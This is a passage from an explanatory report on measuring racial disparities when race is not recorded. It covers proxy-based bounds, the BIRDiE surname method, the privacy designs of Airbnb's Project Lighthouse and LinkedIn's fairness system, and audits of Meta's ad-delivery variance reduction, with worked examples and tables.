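$$\max\{0,\;P(a\mid z)+P(Y{=}1\mid z)-1\}\;\le\;P(a,Y{=}1\mid z)\;\le\;\min\{P(a\mid z),\;P(Y{=}1\mid z)\}.$$

Adding up the lower and upper limits over all values of *z* gives the range of gaps that fit the data. Kallus and colleagues proved that with two groups this range shrinks to a single value only if, for practically every *z*, the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome. Otherwise, an auditor who wants a single value needs a further assumption, such as the one behind the weighted estimator. Even an infinitely large file of applicants would not remove this uncertainty.

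The width of the range depends on the proxies. In a mortgage example, Kallus and colleagues used location and income and got wide ranges. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they used genetic data that predicted race very well and got narrow ranges.

Tax audits are too rare for this approach to establish which group the IRS audits more. Among taxpayers with an inferred probability of being Black of at least 95%, the average probability is 98%, so about 1.8% of them are not Black. The IRS audited 2.0% of these taxpayers. Based on the two files alone, nearly all of those audited could be non-Black. That is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how audits relate to race. Elzayn and colleagues also searched by computer for the smallest and largest gaps consistent with both their data and their assumed signs, and got almost exactly the original range. Narrowing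 it would require more assumptions.

### BIRDiE: using surnames to recover a single figure

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, make a different assumption and get a single figure. Their method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. White voters named Smith, for example, should be as likely to register as Democrats as White voters named Thomas in the same county. Unlike the weighted estimator, BIRDiE allows race itself to affect the outcome in any way.

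Here is how that assumption fixes the gap in an invented county. Of the people with one surname, 80% are Black and 20% White. For a second surname the shares are reversed. Among people with the first surname, 62% are registered Democrats, and among people with the second, 38%. If *x* is the Democratic share among Black voters and *y* the share among White voters, then

$$0.8x+0.2y=0.62,\qquad 0.2x+0.8y=0.38,$$

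which gives *x* = 70% and *y* = 30%, a gap of 40 points. With equal numbers of people under each surname, the weighted estimator would give 57% and 43%, a gap of only 14 points.

A real county has thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns, and a regression finds the best fit. This is much like the CFPB's regression, but it runs separately in each place, so differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods don't count as effects of race.

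Separate regressions are unreliable in small areas, though, and can produce impossible results, such as a rate below zero. BIRDiE avoids this by fitting a probability model. It starts with each person's BISG probabilities and uses them to estimate the outcome rates for each race in each place. It then revises each person's probabilities using their actual outcome, which somewhat raises the estimated probability that a registered Democrat is Black. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize, then averages each group's rates over the places where its members live.

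McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The weighted estimator estimated the gap at 16.8 points, the highest-probability rule at 26.5, and BIRDiE at about 49. They report that BIRDiE cut the error by up to 84% compared with ordinary use of BISG.

They also looked for violations of the surname assumption. Using 1930 census records and a list of Asian surnames, they sorted surnames into nine groups by origin and found that these groups still predicted party slightly after accounting for race and county. When the researchers allowed party registration to differ between the nine groups, their estimates of the share in each party by race changed by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most.

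They then applied BIRDiE to 17 million tax returns for 2019 to see who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction, which lets homeowners subtract mortgage interest from their taxable income.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of filers who claim it | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |
| Average over all filers | $1,400 | $600 | $600 | $2,100 |

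Black filers claim the deduction less often than White filers, and the difference is about what one would expect from their lower rate of having a mortgage. Hispanic filers, however, claim it 2.5 percentage points less often than their rate of having a mortgage would predict. A policy that closed the gap in home ownership might therefore leave part of the gap in this tax benefit.

### Where surnames do predict the outcome

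In the small-business loan comparison, BIRDiE ranked first or second of seven methods at estimating the gaps between White, Black and Hispanic owners, but fourth for all three gaps involving Asian owners.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute this to country of origin. Surnames distinguish communities within the Asian category whose economic circumstances differ greatly. They can therefore predict the choice of lender even among Asian owners in the same postcode, which violates an assumption of BIRDiE. Grouping surnames by origin, as McCartan and colleagues did in North Carolina, might reduce the error. The same problem could affect the Asian figures for the mortgage deduction, and there is no recorded race to check them against.

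The assumption also fails when someone discriminates by name. If a manager rejects applicants because their surnames sound foreign, surname affects the outcome directly. The weighted estimator could then be right, if the auditor's race probabilities account for everything the manager saw. McCartan and colleagues show that within a given place, the weighted estimator and the surname regression almost never agree in practice. Before looking at the results, an auditor therefore has to decide which assumption fits how decisions are made, or risk choosing whichever gap is more convenient.

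Other corrections improve the probabilities. Greengard and Gelman's raking adjusts them to fit known population totals. This also helps BIRDiE and the range between the two estimates, since both need accurate probabilities. But raking doesn't address the relationship between labelling errors and outcomes. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add information about each person's context to the model that predicts race. This improved their estimates of gaps in home-loan and voter data, but the estimates are unbiased only if the predictions meet a condition similar to calibration.

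### What an auditor can verify

| Correction | What it assumes | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Range from proxies alone | The race probabilities are right for the people in the file | Only with some people whose race is known |
| Range between the two estimates | The same, and the two covariances have the same sign | Only with some people whose race is known |
| BIRDiE | The same as the first, and surname is unrelated to the outcome within a race and place | Partly, by adding surname groups and seeing whether the result moves |
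| Raking | The population totals are correct and cover the right people | The totals, yes; their effect on the gap, only with known race |

Most of these checks require recorded race, which the auditor lacks. An auditor who has it for some people still needs the inference, because the gap among those people may differ from the gap in the whole population. Among the matched North Carolina taxpayers, the true gap in audit rates was 0.84 percentage points, but it rose to 1.28 when Elzayn and colleagues reweighted them to resemble taxpayers nationally. Both covariances were positive before and after reweighting. An unrepresentative sample can therefore misstate the size of a gap and still show which way each estimate errs, which is all an auditor needs from it to use the range.

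## Airbnb: inferring race behind privacy protections

Unlike the IRS and most lenders, Airbnb has photographs of many of the people whose treatment it wants to audit. Hosts who rent out homes on its website can refuse a traveller's request to book. After Black travellers described such refusals under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, the company began a series of anti-discrimination measures, and in 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse to measure how race affects bookings in the United States. An outside partner looks at guests' first names and profile photographs and judges what race other people would take them to be. The project does not ask guests their race. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), who all worked on the company's anti-discrimination team, explain the method in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*.

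### Why perceived race

A host who refuses a guest because of race acts on what he believes the guest's race to be. Discrimination depends on perception "regardless of whether that perception is accurate", as Airbnb explains to its users. A guest might describe himself as Black while hosts think he is White and accept his requests as readily as any White guest's. An audit by self-reported race would count his bookings with those of Black guests, and so understate discrimination against guests whom hosts perceive as Black.

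This reasoning applies only when somebody forms an impression of the person. The IRS program selects tax returns without relying on any such impression, so self-reported race is the better standard there.

Even at Airbnb, the partner's race labels don't perfectly match what hosts perceive. Since 2018, hosts have seen a guest's first name before accepting a booking but the photograph only afterward, while the partner sees both. The partner may label a guest named Michael as Black because of his photograph, although the host deciding on his request has only a name that gives little indication of race. If hosts now discriminate mainly by name, labels based partly on photographs will group together guests whom hosts perceive differently, which will shrink the measured gap.

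### Who sees what

An Airbnb analyst first counts how many times hosts accepted and refused each guest's requests. These counts can identify people. If only one guest had 11 acceptances and one refusal, anyone with access to Airbnb's booking records could find that guest's row. Before adding information about race, software therefore makes the file *k*-anonymous, meaning every row has the same counts as at least *k* − 1 others. It averages the counts of similar guests and deletes unusual ones. Basu and colleagues illustrate this with five guests and *k* = 2.

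| Guest | Accepted / refused | After averaging | Perceived race | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1.5 | White | White |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1.5 | White | Black |
| 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | White | White |
| 4 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Black | Black |
| 5 | 11 / 1 | deleted | – | – |

The software then replaces each account number with a random one. It writes the random number, first name and photograph to a separate file, encrypted so that only the partner can open it. Airbnb keeps no list connecting the random numbers to accounts.

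People at the partner organisation judge each guest's race. They see names and faces but no booking records, and Airbnb does not let them use face-recognition software, which it thinks needs more scrutiny first. They send back only the random numbers and the races, encrypted for Airbnb's anti-discrimination team, whose software joins the races to the counts.

At this point guests 1 and 2 have identical rows and the same race label. Anyone who knew that guest 1 was in the file, and how the software had grouped the counts, could work out his label. To prevent this, the software changes labels at random until every set of identical rows contains at least *p* different races. Here *p* is 2, so the software changes guest 2's label to Black. It then removes the random numbers and deletes the files exchanged with the partner. The final table is kept for 30 days.

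In an example this small, the privacy protection erases the difference in acceptance rates. Hosts accepted 50% of requests from the three remaining White guests and 67% of those from the Black guest, but in the final table both rates are 54.5%. The protection distorts the rates only slightly in a large dataset. Basu and colleagues chose *k* = 5 and *p* = 2, and in most of their simulations fewer than 1% of rows belonged to a set with only one race.

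The simulations tested whether Airbnb could still tell if a change to its website had narrowed the gap. With 400,000 booking requests and a true narrowing of 1 percentage point, the average estimate was 0.97 points at *k* = 5 and 0.89 at *k* = 100. At *k* = 5, the smallest change Airbnb could reliably detect grew by up to 20%, but Airbnb could offset this by running each test longer. The simulations assigned guests to groups directly, so they did not account for any mistakes the partner makes about how hosts perceive guests' race.

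Basu and colleagues also rate the ways someone could defeat the system. The most likely is that an employee of the partner matches profile photographs to public ones and compiles a list of named people by race. Someone on Airbnb's team could alter the software to keep the link between random numbers and accounts. Basu and colleagues consider this unlikely, but it would expose everyone in the file.

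### The booking gap

Airbnb published its first results in December 2022, using a random sample of 750,000 booking requests from 2021. Guests perceived as White got the booking they asked for 94.1% of the time and guests perceived as Black 91.4%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. By 2023 the rates were 96.2% and 94.8%, a gap of 1.4 points, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The rates for guests perceived as Asian and Hispanic both rose from 93.4% to just under 96%. (Airbnb's 2022 web page gives 94.4% for Hispanic guests, but this is probably an error, since the later report and Fortune (2022) both have 93.4%.) In September 2026 the company's website still presented the 2024 update as its latest.

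Airbnb says the gap was nearly halved, but the improvement looks smaller when the two groups' failure rates are compared as a ratio. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' booking attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of White guests', a rate 46% higher. In 2023 the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%, a rate 37% higher. Had the ratio stayed the same, the gap would still have fallen to about 1.7 points because fewer bookings failed overall. Some of Airbnb's changes, such as making unanswered requests more prominent to hosts, would have helped every group.

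These rates also reflect more than refusals by hosts, because they include Instant Book, which accounts for most reservations and lets guests who meet a host's conditions book without approval. Black guests had fewer reviews than White guests, and guests without reviews are less likely to get a booking. Some of the gap may therefore come from the platform's rules or from hosts' caution about guests without reviews.

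The data did let Airbnb check one remedy, hiding photographs until after acceptance, which had narrowed the Black–White gap by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of the gap at the time. Airbnb then focused on making more guests eligible for Instant Book. Measuring effects this small requires accurate labels. Basu and colleagues say BISG proved too inaccurate for this in preliminary internal research, but they do not publish the comparison.

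Project Lighthouse's data can't settle an individual complaint, because it contains no identities and the project's design prevents anyone from tracing a row to a booking. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a Black woman in Georgia is suing Airbnb and a property owner over an alleged refusal to rent. She could not use the data to find out whether that owner treats Black guests differently.

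### LinkedIn's encrypted calculation

LinkedIn wants to know whether its algorithms rank members and recommend content equally well for each racial group. About 6% of its American members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. This group is too small for most tests and differs from the members who did not answer. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining the survey answers with BISG estimates for other members. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system now in use.

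It divides the data between two teams within the company. A testing team has the race probabilities, and a product team has the algorithm's scores and results. To match their records, each team encrypts its member numbers and passes them to the other team, which encrypts them again. The order doesn't affect the result of this encryption, so a member ends up with the same code in both files. The testing team can match the codes without learning whose they are.

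The product team encrypts its results with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose three members have probabilities of being Black of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and results of 1, 0 and 1. The testing team, which can't read the results, multiplies each one by the member's probability and adds the products to get an encrypted 0.8. It does the same with an encrypted 1 in place of each result and gets an encrypted 1.0. It then multiplies both totals by a secret number, say 10, and returns them. The product team, which never sees the probabilities, decrypts 8 and 10 and divides them to get an average of 80% for Black members.

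This is the same weighted estimator that Chen and colleagues analysed. Encryption barely affects it; on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was correct to within 0.0003. Any error in the BISG estimates carries over into the result.

Osoba and colleagues report two tests of ranking systems, neither of which found a statistically significant gap. These results are less reassuring than they seem. Like the p-values in Colorado's draft test, the margins of error don't account for mistakes in the inferred race. Members whose names and addresses reveal little about their race count almost equally towards every group, which pulls a measured gap towards zero. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, even though two averages can differ significantly when their intervals overlap.

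### Hiding each label with random errors

Encryption does not stop someone from running many tests and comparing the results to work out one person's answer. LinkedIn's defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any individual. A random procedure *M* satisfies the version LinkedIn uses if, for any two answers *x* and *x′* that a person might have given and any set *S* of possible outputs,

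$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

When ε is small, any given output is about equally likely whatever the person's true answer is, so seeing it reveals little about that answer. LinkedIn applies the procedure to each survey answer before using it, while Meta's system for measuring advertisements adds random noise to the totals.

The simplest such procedure changes some labels at random. Suppose a computer keeps each person's label with probability 3/4 and flips it with probability 1/4. A Black person is then three times as likely as a White person to end up with the label "Black", so *e*<sup>ε</sup> is 3. Anyone with that label can plausibly say that the computer flipped it.

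The auditor can still recover the gap. Let *m*<sub>B</sub> and *m*<sub>W</sub> be the true averages for two groups of equal size. Three quarters of the people labelled Black are Black and one quarter are White, and the reverse is true of those labelled White. The measured gap is

$$\left(\tfrac34 m_B+\tfrac14 m_W\right)-\left(\tfrac14 m_B+\tfrac34 m_W\right)=\tfrac12\,(m_B-m_W).$$

If lenders approve 80% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants, the auditor measures rates of 82.5% and 87.5% using the labels. Doubling the 5-point difference gives the correct 10. It also doubles the random error, so the audit needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

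The multiplier changes when the groups differ in size. If only a tenth of the applicants are Black, flipping one label in four leaves the measured gap at about 21% of the true gap, so the auditor multiplies by 4.7 instead of 2. The auditor can calculate the multiplier from the flipping rate and the share of people with each label, without knowing anyone's true race.

LinkedIn flips far fewer answers, only 5.26%. A member of a given group is therefore about 90 times as likely to have that group's label as a member of any one other group. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is weak on its own, and they also rely on encryption, prompt deletion and minimum group sizes.

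An auditor cannot correct BISG's errors this way because they are not random. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 Black applicants and 70 of 100 White applicants, a gap of 20 points. BISG mislabels 25 in each group, the same one in four. But the mislabelled Black applicants live in rich areas, where the lender approves 20 of the 25, and the mislabelled White applicants live in poor areas, where it approves 10 of the 25. The people labelled Black then have 30 + 10 = 40 approvals out of 100, and the people labelled White have 60 + 20 = 80. The measured gap is 40 points, and doubling it gives 80 instead of the true 20. To correct the gap, the auditor would need to know who was mislabelled, as well as how many.

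### Whether a more accurate guess is better

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the most accurate guess at a sensitive attribute gives the best estimate of a gap between groups. The researchers used a set of income records that includes people's sex. A model that predicted who had a high income was 11.5 percentage points less likely to recognise female high earners than male ones. The researchers then hid the sex column, guessed each person's sex in several ways, and measured the gap again using those guesses.

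| How they guessed sex | Accuracy | Measured gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Logistic regression, three inputs | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate of these methods came closest to the actual gap, while the support vector machine, though more accurate, nearly doubled it. But the most accurate method came second, and all four methods' accuracies were within two percentage points of one another. The experiment therefore shows that small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for choosing a method, not that auditors should prefer less accurate ones.

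A proof in the same paper shows that even the most accurate possible guess of race can produce a gap of 100 percentage points where none exists, if the guess relies on the same fact as the decision. For example, a lender might approve everyone in one district and nobody elsewhere, when living in that district is also the best available clue to race. Everyone labelled as one race would then be approved and everyone labelled as the other refused, even if the lender approves creditworthy people of both races equally often.

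Awasthi and colleagues also find that labelling errors split unevenly between groups can distort the measured gap less than errors split evenly, provided that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose 50 people are mislabelled in a sample of 100 Black and 100 White people. If 25 in each group are mislabelled, the measured gap is half the true one. If all 50 are Black people labelled White, the measured gap is two thirds of the true one, because everyone labelled Black is Black and a third of those labelled White are Black. An auditor needs some people whose race is known to tell which case applies, and Awasthi and colleagues propose a way to choose them so that fewer are needed.

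Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that three suitable weak proxies can replace such a sample. A simplified case shows why three might be enough. If there are two equal groups, and three proxies are each right 75% of the time and err independently, any two proxies agree on 62.5% of people. An auditor who sees that rate for all three pairs can work backwards to the 75% without knowing anyone's race, then correct the measured gap between groups for the proxies' errors. Weak proxies also reveal less about each person.

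Three proxies that err independently are hard to find. The errors in first names, surnames and addresses are related, for the same reasons that the independence assumptions behind BISG and BIFSG fail. If two proxies are wrong about the same people, they agree more often, and the auditor overestimates their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore safer to use when a computer adds the errors deliberately than when they come from the proxies auditors usually have.

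### Objections that remain

**Consent.** Airbnb emailed users about Project Lighthouse. It might use their names and photographs unless they opted out by 31 August 2020, according to Airbnb's *How you can help us fight discrimination* (2020). A user who never opened the email did not agree to have a stranger judge their race. The company replies that it uses only information people already share and doesn't connect the result to their accounts. It also still lets them opt out. Asking everyone for permission first would be more respectful, but the sample would probably be small and unrepresentative, as it was in LinkedIn's survey, which only 6% answered.

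People who do this work are uneasy about it too. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners and other professionals for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Some had no access to personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data. The interviews raised questions about what meaningful consent would require and whether a private company should infer anyone's race at all. Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that companies should simply have easier access to the data.

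A company that builds a tool to guess race or sex for an audit may later find other uses for it, as Awasthi and colleagues warn. A government could also demand the results. To limit these risks, Airbnb and LinkedIn delete the data, and LinkedIn never stores its estimates in readable form. These steps protect people from a demand for an old file, but the company keeps the names, the photographs or addresses, and the software, so a court or a new owner could have it repeat the inference without the safeguards. Basu and colleagues claim only that their file should give an attacker little beyond what the names and photographs already reveal.

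*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the guesses of several name-based tools with how 19,924 scholars described themselves. Errors were much more common for some groups than others. A tool that offers only "man" and "woman" misclassifies every non-binary person. Argyle and Barber found that errors in guessing race were also uneven across groups of Florida voters. Critics consider a wrong label harmful in itself because it overrides what people say about themselves.

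LinkedIn replies that it calculates only probabilities of a member's race, which it soon deletes, and never assigns anyone a race. No member sees a wrong label or is treated differently because of one. But errors still affect the audit's findings, and the audit is most likely to miss mistreatment of groups that the method recognises poorly.

Inference also treats race or gender as a fact that outsiders can read from a name or face. Airbnb has a good answer to this objection, since it claims to measure only how others see a guest. But it uses the partner's judgment to represent the perceptions of thousands of hosts, who may see the same guest differently. Basu and colleagues list using several judges per guest as future work.

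LinkedIn cannot give that answer, because BISG estimates how people would describe themselves on a census form. Osoba and colleagues instead cite Rieke and colleagues' point that race is socially constructed but the inequality based on it is real. They use the government's categories because most Americans recognise them, but admit that these fit some people badly. The version LinkedIn uses has no category for people of Middle Eastern descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it.

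## Meta's advertisements: audits that see only group totals

Airbnb and LinkedIn audit themselves, so they can link each person's inferred race to what happened to that person. Outsiders who audit Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, can't do this because Meta doesn't say who saw an ad. It tells advertisers how many people saw the ad and breaks the total down by age, sex and region, but not by race.

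Researchers have still shown that Meta delivers some ads unequally. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook ads aimed at broad audiences. They found that Facebook's own choices skewed who saw the ads by race and sex, including for job and housing ads.

Much of this comes from the way Meta chooses which ad to show. Whenever it has space to fill, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The winner is the ad with the highest total value, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as

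$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or take another action the advertiser wants. If the model predicts that men are more likely to click on a particular job ad, the ad wins more auctions for men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

### Two ads, one audience

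A single ad can't show that these predictions are responsible. It may reach fewer women because other advertisers bid more for women's attention, or because more men were online that day. Auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, aimed at the same audience, and compare who saw each. Competition from other advertisers affects both ads equally, so a difference between their audiences suggests that Meta's system treats their content differently. In one pair, the first ad was for hip-hop and the second was for music in general. If Black users were 60% of the people who saw the first ad and 50% of those who saw the second, the skew would be 10 percentage points.

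*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes this as the only known way to isolate the algorithm's role from outside. In a 2021 audit, the same researchers used it to show that differences in qualifications could not explain a skew by sex in the delivery of job ads.

Meta reports viewers' sex but not their race, so auditors use location to infer race. In North Carolina, they divide the state's media markets into two sets and select only Black voters from one and only White voters from the other. They upload the voters' names and locations, and Meta matches as many as it can to user accounts. If Meta reports 600 viewers in the first set of markets and 400 in the second, the auditors count 600 Black and 400 White viewers. Some audits repeat the test with the two sets swapped, in case the region itself affects ad delivery.

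These audits require a list of people whose race is known. The auditors use voter registers, but only six Southern states record race in theirs. Anywhere else, the auditors would have to infer it.

### The settlement

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta's system for housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and to stop offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which began adjusting the delivery of housing ads in January 2023. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover.

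"Variance" here means the mismatch between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did. Let *e*<sub>g</sub> be group *g*'s share of all the ads of any kind that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the past 30 days, and let *d*<sub>g</sub> be the group's share of the showings, or impressions, of this particular ad. Then

$$V=\tfrac12\sum_g |e_g-d_g|.$$

Suppose the eligible audience is 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's impressions are split 70%, 8%, 12% and 10%. The variance is half the sum of the differences (10 + 7 + 3 + 0), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions to other groups to match the eligible audience.

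Users report their own sex, but Meta's user database contains neither stated nor inferred race. The system therefore runs BISG on surnames and postcodes, with a 50% cut-off, and adds random noise to the group totals for differential privacy. If a group is getting too few impressions, the system raises the ad's bids for some users and lowers them for others. A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid for each user, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race.

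The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads whose variance had to stay within 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024.

| | Target share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Inferred race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
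| Inferred race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the race labels behind it. When Guidehouse also tried a 60% cut-off on artificial data, the share of ads within the 10% limit rose by about 2 percentage points, less than the margin by which Meta had met its targets.

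Guidehouse calls the 50% cut-off best practice and cites the CFPB's 2014 paper on BISG in support, but in that paper the CFPB argued for using probabilities instead.

### An outside test

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system using people's recorded race. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, aimed at North Carolina voters. They declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs where they measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

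The researchers had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated the audience's make-up from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. This method makes the system look more precise than it may be, but it could not explain such a large change in delivery. Black users received 60–65% of the hair-care ad's impressions without the system and 43–44% with it. They made up about 43% of the accounts Meta had matched to the voter lists.

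But with the same budget, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average when the system was on, and advertisers paid 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six hair-care pairs, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. The voluntary extension had much less effect than the version for housing. When the researchers declared the hair-care ad to be a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of the impressions, though this was the only ad they tested in those categories.

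The targets allow unequal treatment. They count impressions rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal delivery. They also give every ad the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving most impressions unadjusted, though Imana, Shen and colleagues don't show that it does.

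The U.S. government told the court that the settlement, and with it the court's oversight, was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then. Anyone with an advertising account could investigate by repeating the outside test, which needs only the data Meta gives every advertiser.

### From measuring to steering

A wrong label in an audit distorts only the measurement, but Meta's system uses the same kind of label to decide where to show an ad next, so errors can affect who sees it.

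Suppose 1,000 users are eligible for an ad, 200 of them Black. BISG labels 100 of the Black users as Black and the other 100 as White, and it labels all 800 White users correctly. If everyone sees the same number of ads overall, the system's target is to give 10% of the ad's impressions to users labelled Black, and it meets that target. But suppose that, among the users labelled White, the ad reaches Black users half as often as White users. The 100 mislabelled Black users then get about 5% of all impressions. The measured variance is zero, even though Black users make up 20% of the audience and get only about 15% of the impressions.

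The lenders in the simulation by Greenwald and colleagues produced a similar result by approving applicants whom BISG labels Black. This could happen without Meta trying to manipulate the measure, because the system is built to reduce measured variance and can't detect a shortfall that doesn't show up in the labels.

The real system probably does better than the example, because it doesn't set bids by label. If mislabelled Black users resemble other Black users in Meta's data, the model will tend to raise bids for them too. The North Carolina test supports this, since delivery moved towards the eligible mix when measured by recorded race as well as by BISG. But the test covered only six ads in one state.

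Imana, Shen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. However, they had records of people's race, while Meta would have to infer it to assign each user to a campaign. A user whose race was inferred wrongly would be reached with another group's budget.

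### How wrong labels hide a skew

Inferring race would let outside auditors run paired tests in any state, but they couldn't use most of the corrections designed for lending or tax data. Those corrections require both the race probabilities and the outcome for each person. An auditor of Meta knows the probabilities for everyone on the uploaded list, but not which of them saw the ad.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann model what happens when such an auditor uploads equal numbers of people labelled Black and White. The second ad is neutral and reaches a share *R* of everyone. The first reaches a share *RS* of Black people and *R*(2 − *S*) of everyone else. If *S* is 1 there is no skew, and if it is below 1 Black people see the first ad less often. With recorded race and equal groups, Black people are half the viewers of the second ad and *S*/2 of the first, so the true skew is

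$$D=\frac{1-S}{2}.$$

The labels have two error rates. The false discovery rate, *p*, is the share of people labelled Black who are not Black, which equals one minus precision. The second, *q*, is the share of people labelled White who are Black.

If there is no skew, wrong labels don't affect the result. The auditor's audience may contain far fewer Black people than intended, but both ads go to that audience at the same rate. People labelled Black make up half the viewers of each ad, so the measured difference is zero.

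If there is a skew, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann prove that wrong labels always make it look smaller. The algorithm in their model responds to true race, so when each labelled group contains people of both races, the two groups' delivery rates move closer together. Their equations simplify to

$$D_{\text{inferred}}=D\times\frac{1-p-q}{1+(1-S)(p-q)}.$$

The numerator is the Black share of people labelled Black minus the Black share of people labelled White. This difference also determined how much mixing alone shrank the gap in North Carolina car premiums. The denominator is close to 1 when the skew is small.

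In the example, the auditor uploads 15,000 people with each label, *R* is 6.5% and *S* is 0.87. The error rates come from applying BISG with a 50% cut-off to North Carolina voters. Half the people labelled Black are not Black, and 14% of those labelled White are Black. A skew is statistically significant if its *z*-score, the difference divided by its standard error, is above 1.64.

| | First ad, Black / White viewers | Second ad, Black / White viewers | Skew in points | *z*-score |
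|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | 848 / 1,102 | 975 / 975 | 6.5 | 4.07 |
| BISG labels | 976 / 1,065 | 975 / 975 | 2.2 | 1.39 |
| BISG labels, corrected | 544 / 1,429 | 625 / 1,265 | 5.5 | 3.73 |

The skew is clear when the auditor uses recorded race. With BISG labels instead, it shrinks by two thirds and is no longer significant, so the auditor would report no evidence of bias.

These labels are unusually poor. With the error rates from Xin and colleagues' study of North Carolina drivers, the measured skew would be about 4 points, with a *z*-score of about 2.5, and the auditor would detect it.

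### Correcting the totals

The last row of the table shows the correction that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose. The auditor first estimates the error rates on people whose race is known, ideally from the same population as the audience. Let *x* be the share of Black people who saw the first ad and *y* the share of everyone else who did. Of the 15,000 people labelled Black, 976 saw it, or 6.51%. Of the 15,000 labelled White, 1,065 did, or 7.10%. Therefore

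$$0.498x+0.502y=0.0651,\qquad 0.144x+0.856y=0.0710,$$

which gives *x* = 5.7% and *y* = 7.3%. The average of the two is *R*, and *x* divided by *R* is *S*, so the auditor recovers both from the totals alone. BIRDiE separates mixed groups in much the same way, using surnames. The auditor then multiplies *x* and *y* by the estimated numbers of Black and White people on the list to get the corrected counts. (The corrected skew is 5.5 points instead of 6.5 because only a third of the people on the list are Black.)

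Imana, Korolova and Heidemann then simulated audiences of different sizes and BISG with different cut-offs. The table shows the values of *S* at which an auditor with recorded race would detect the skew but one using uncorrected labels would miss it.

| People targeted | 50% cut-off | 70% cut-off | 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.87–0.91 |
| 30,000 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
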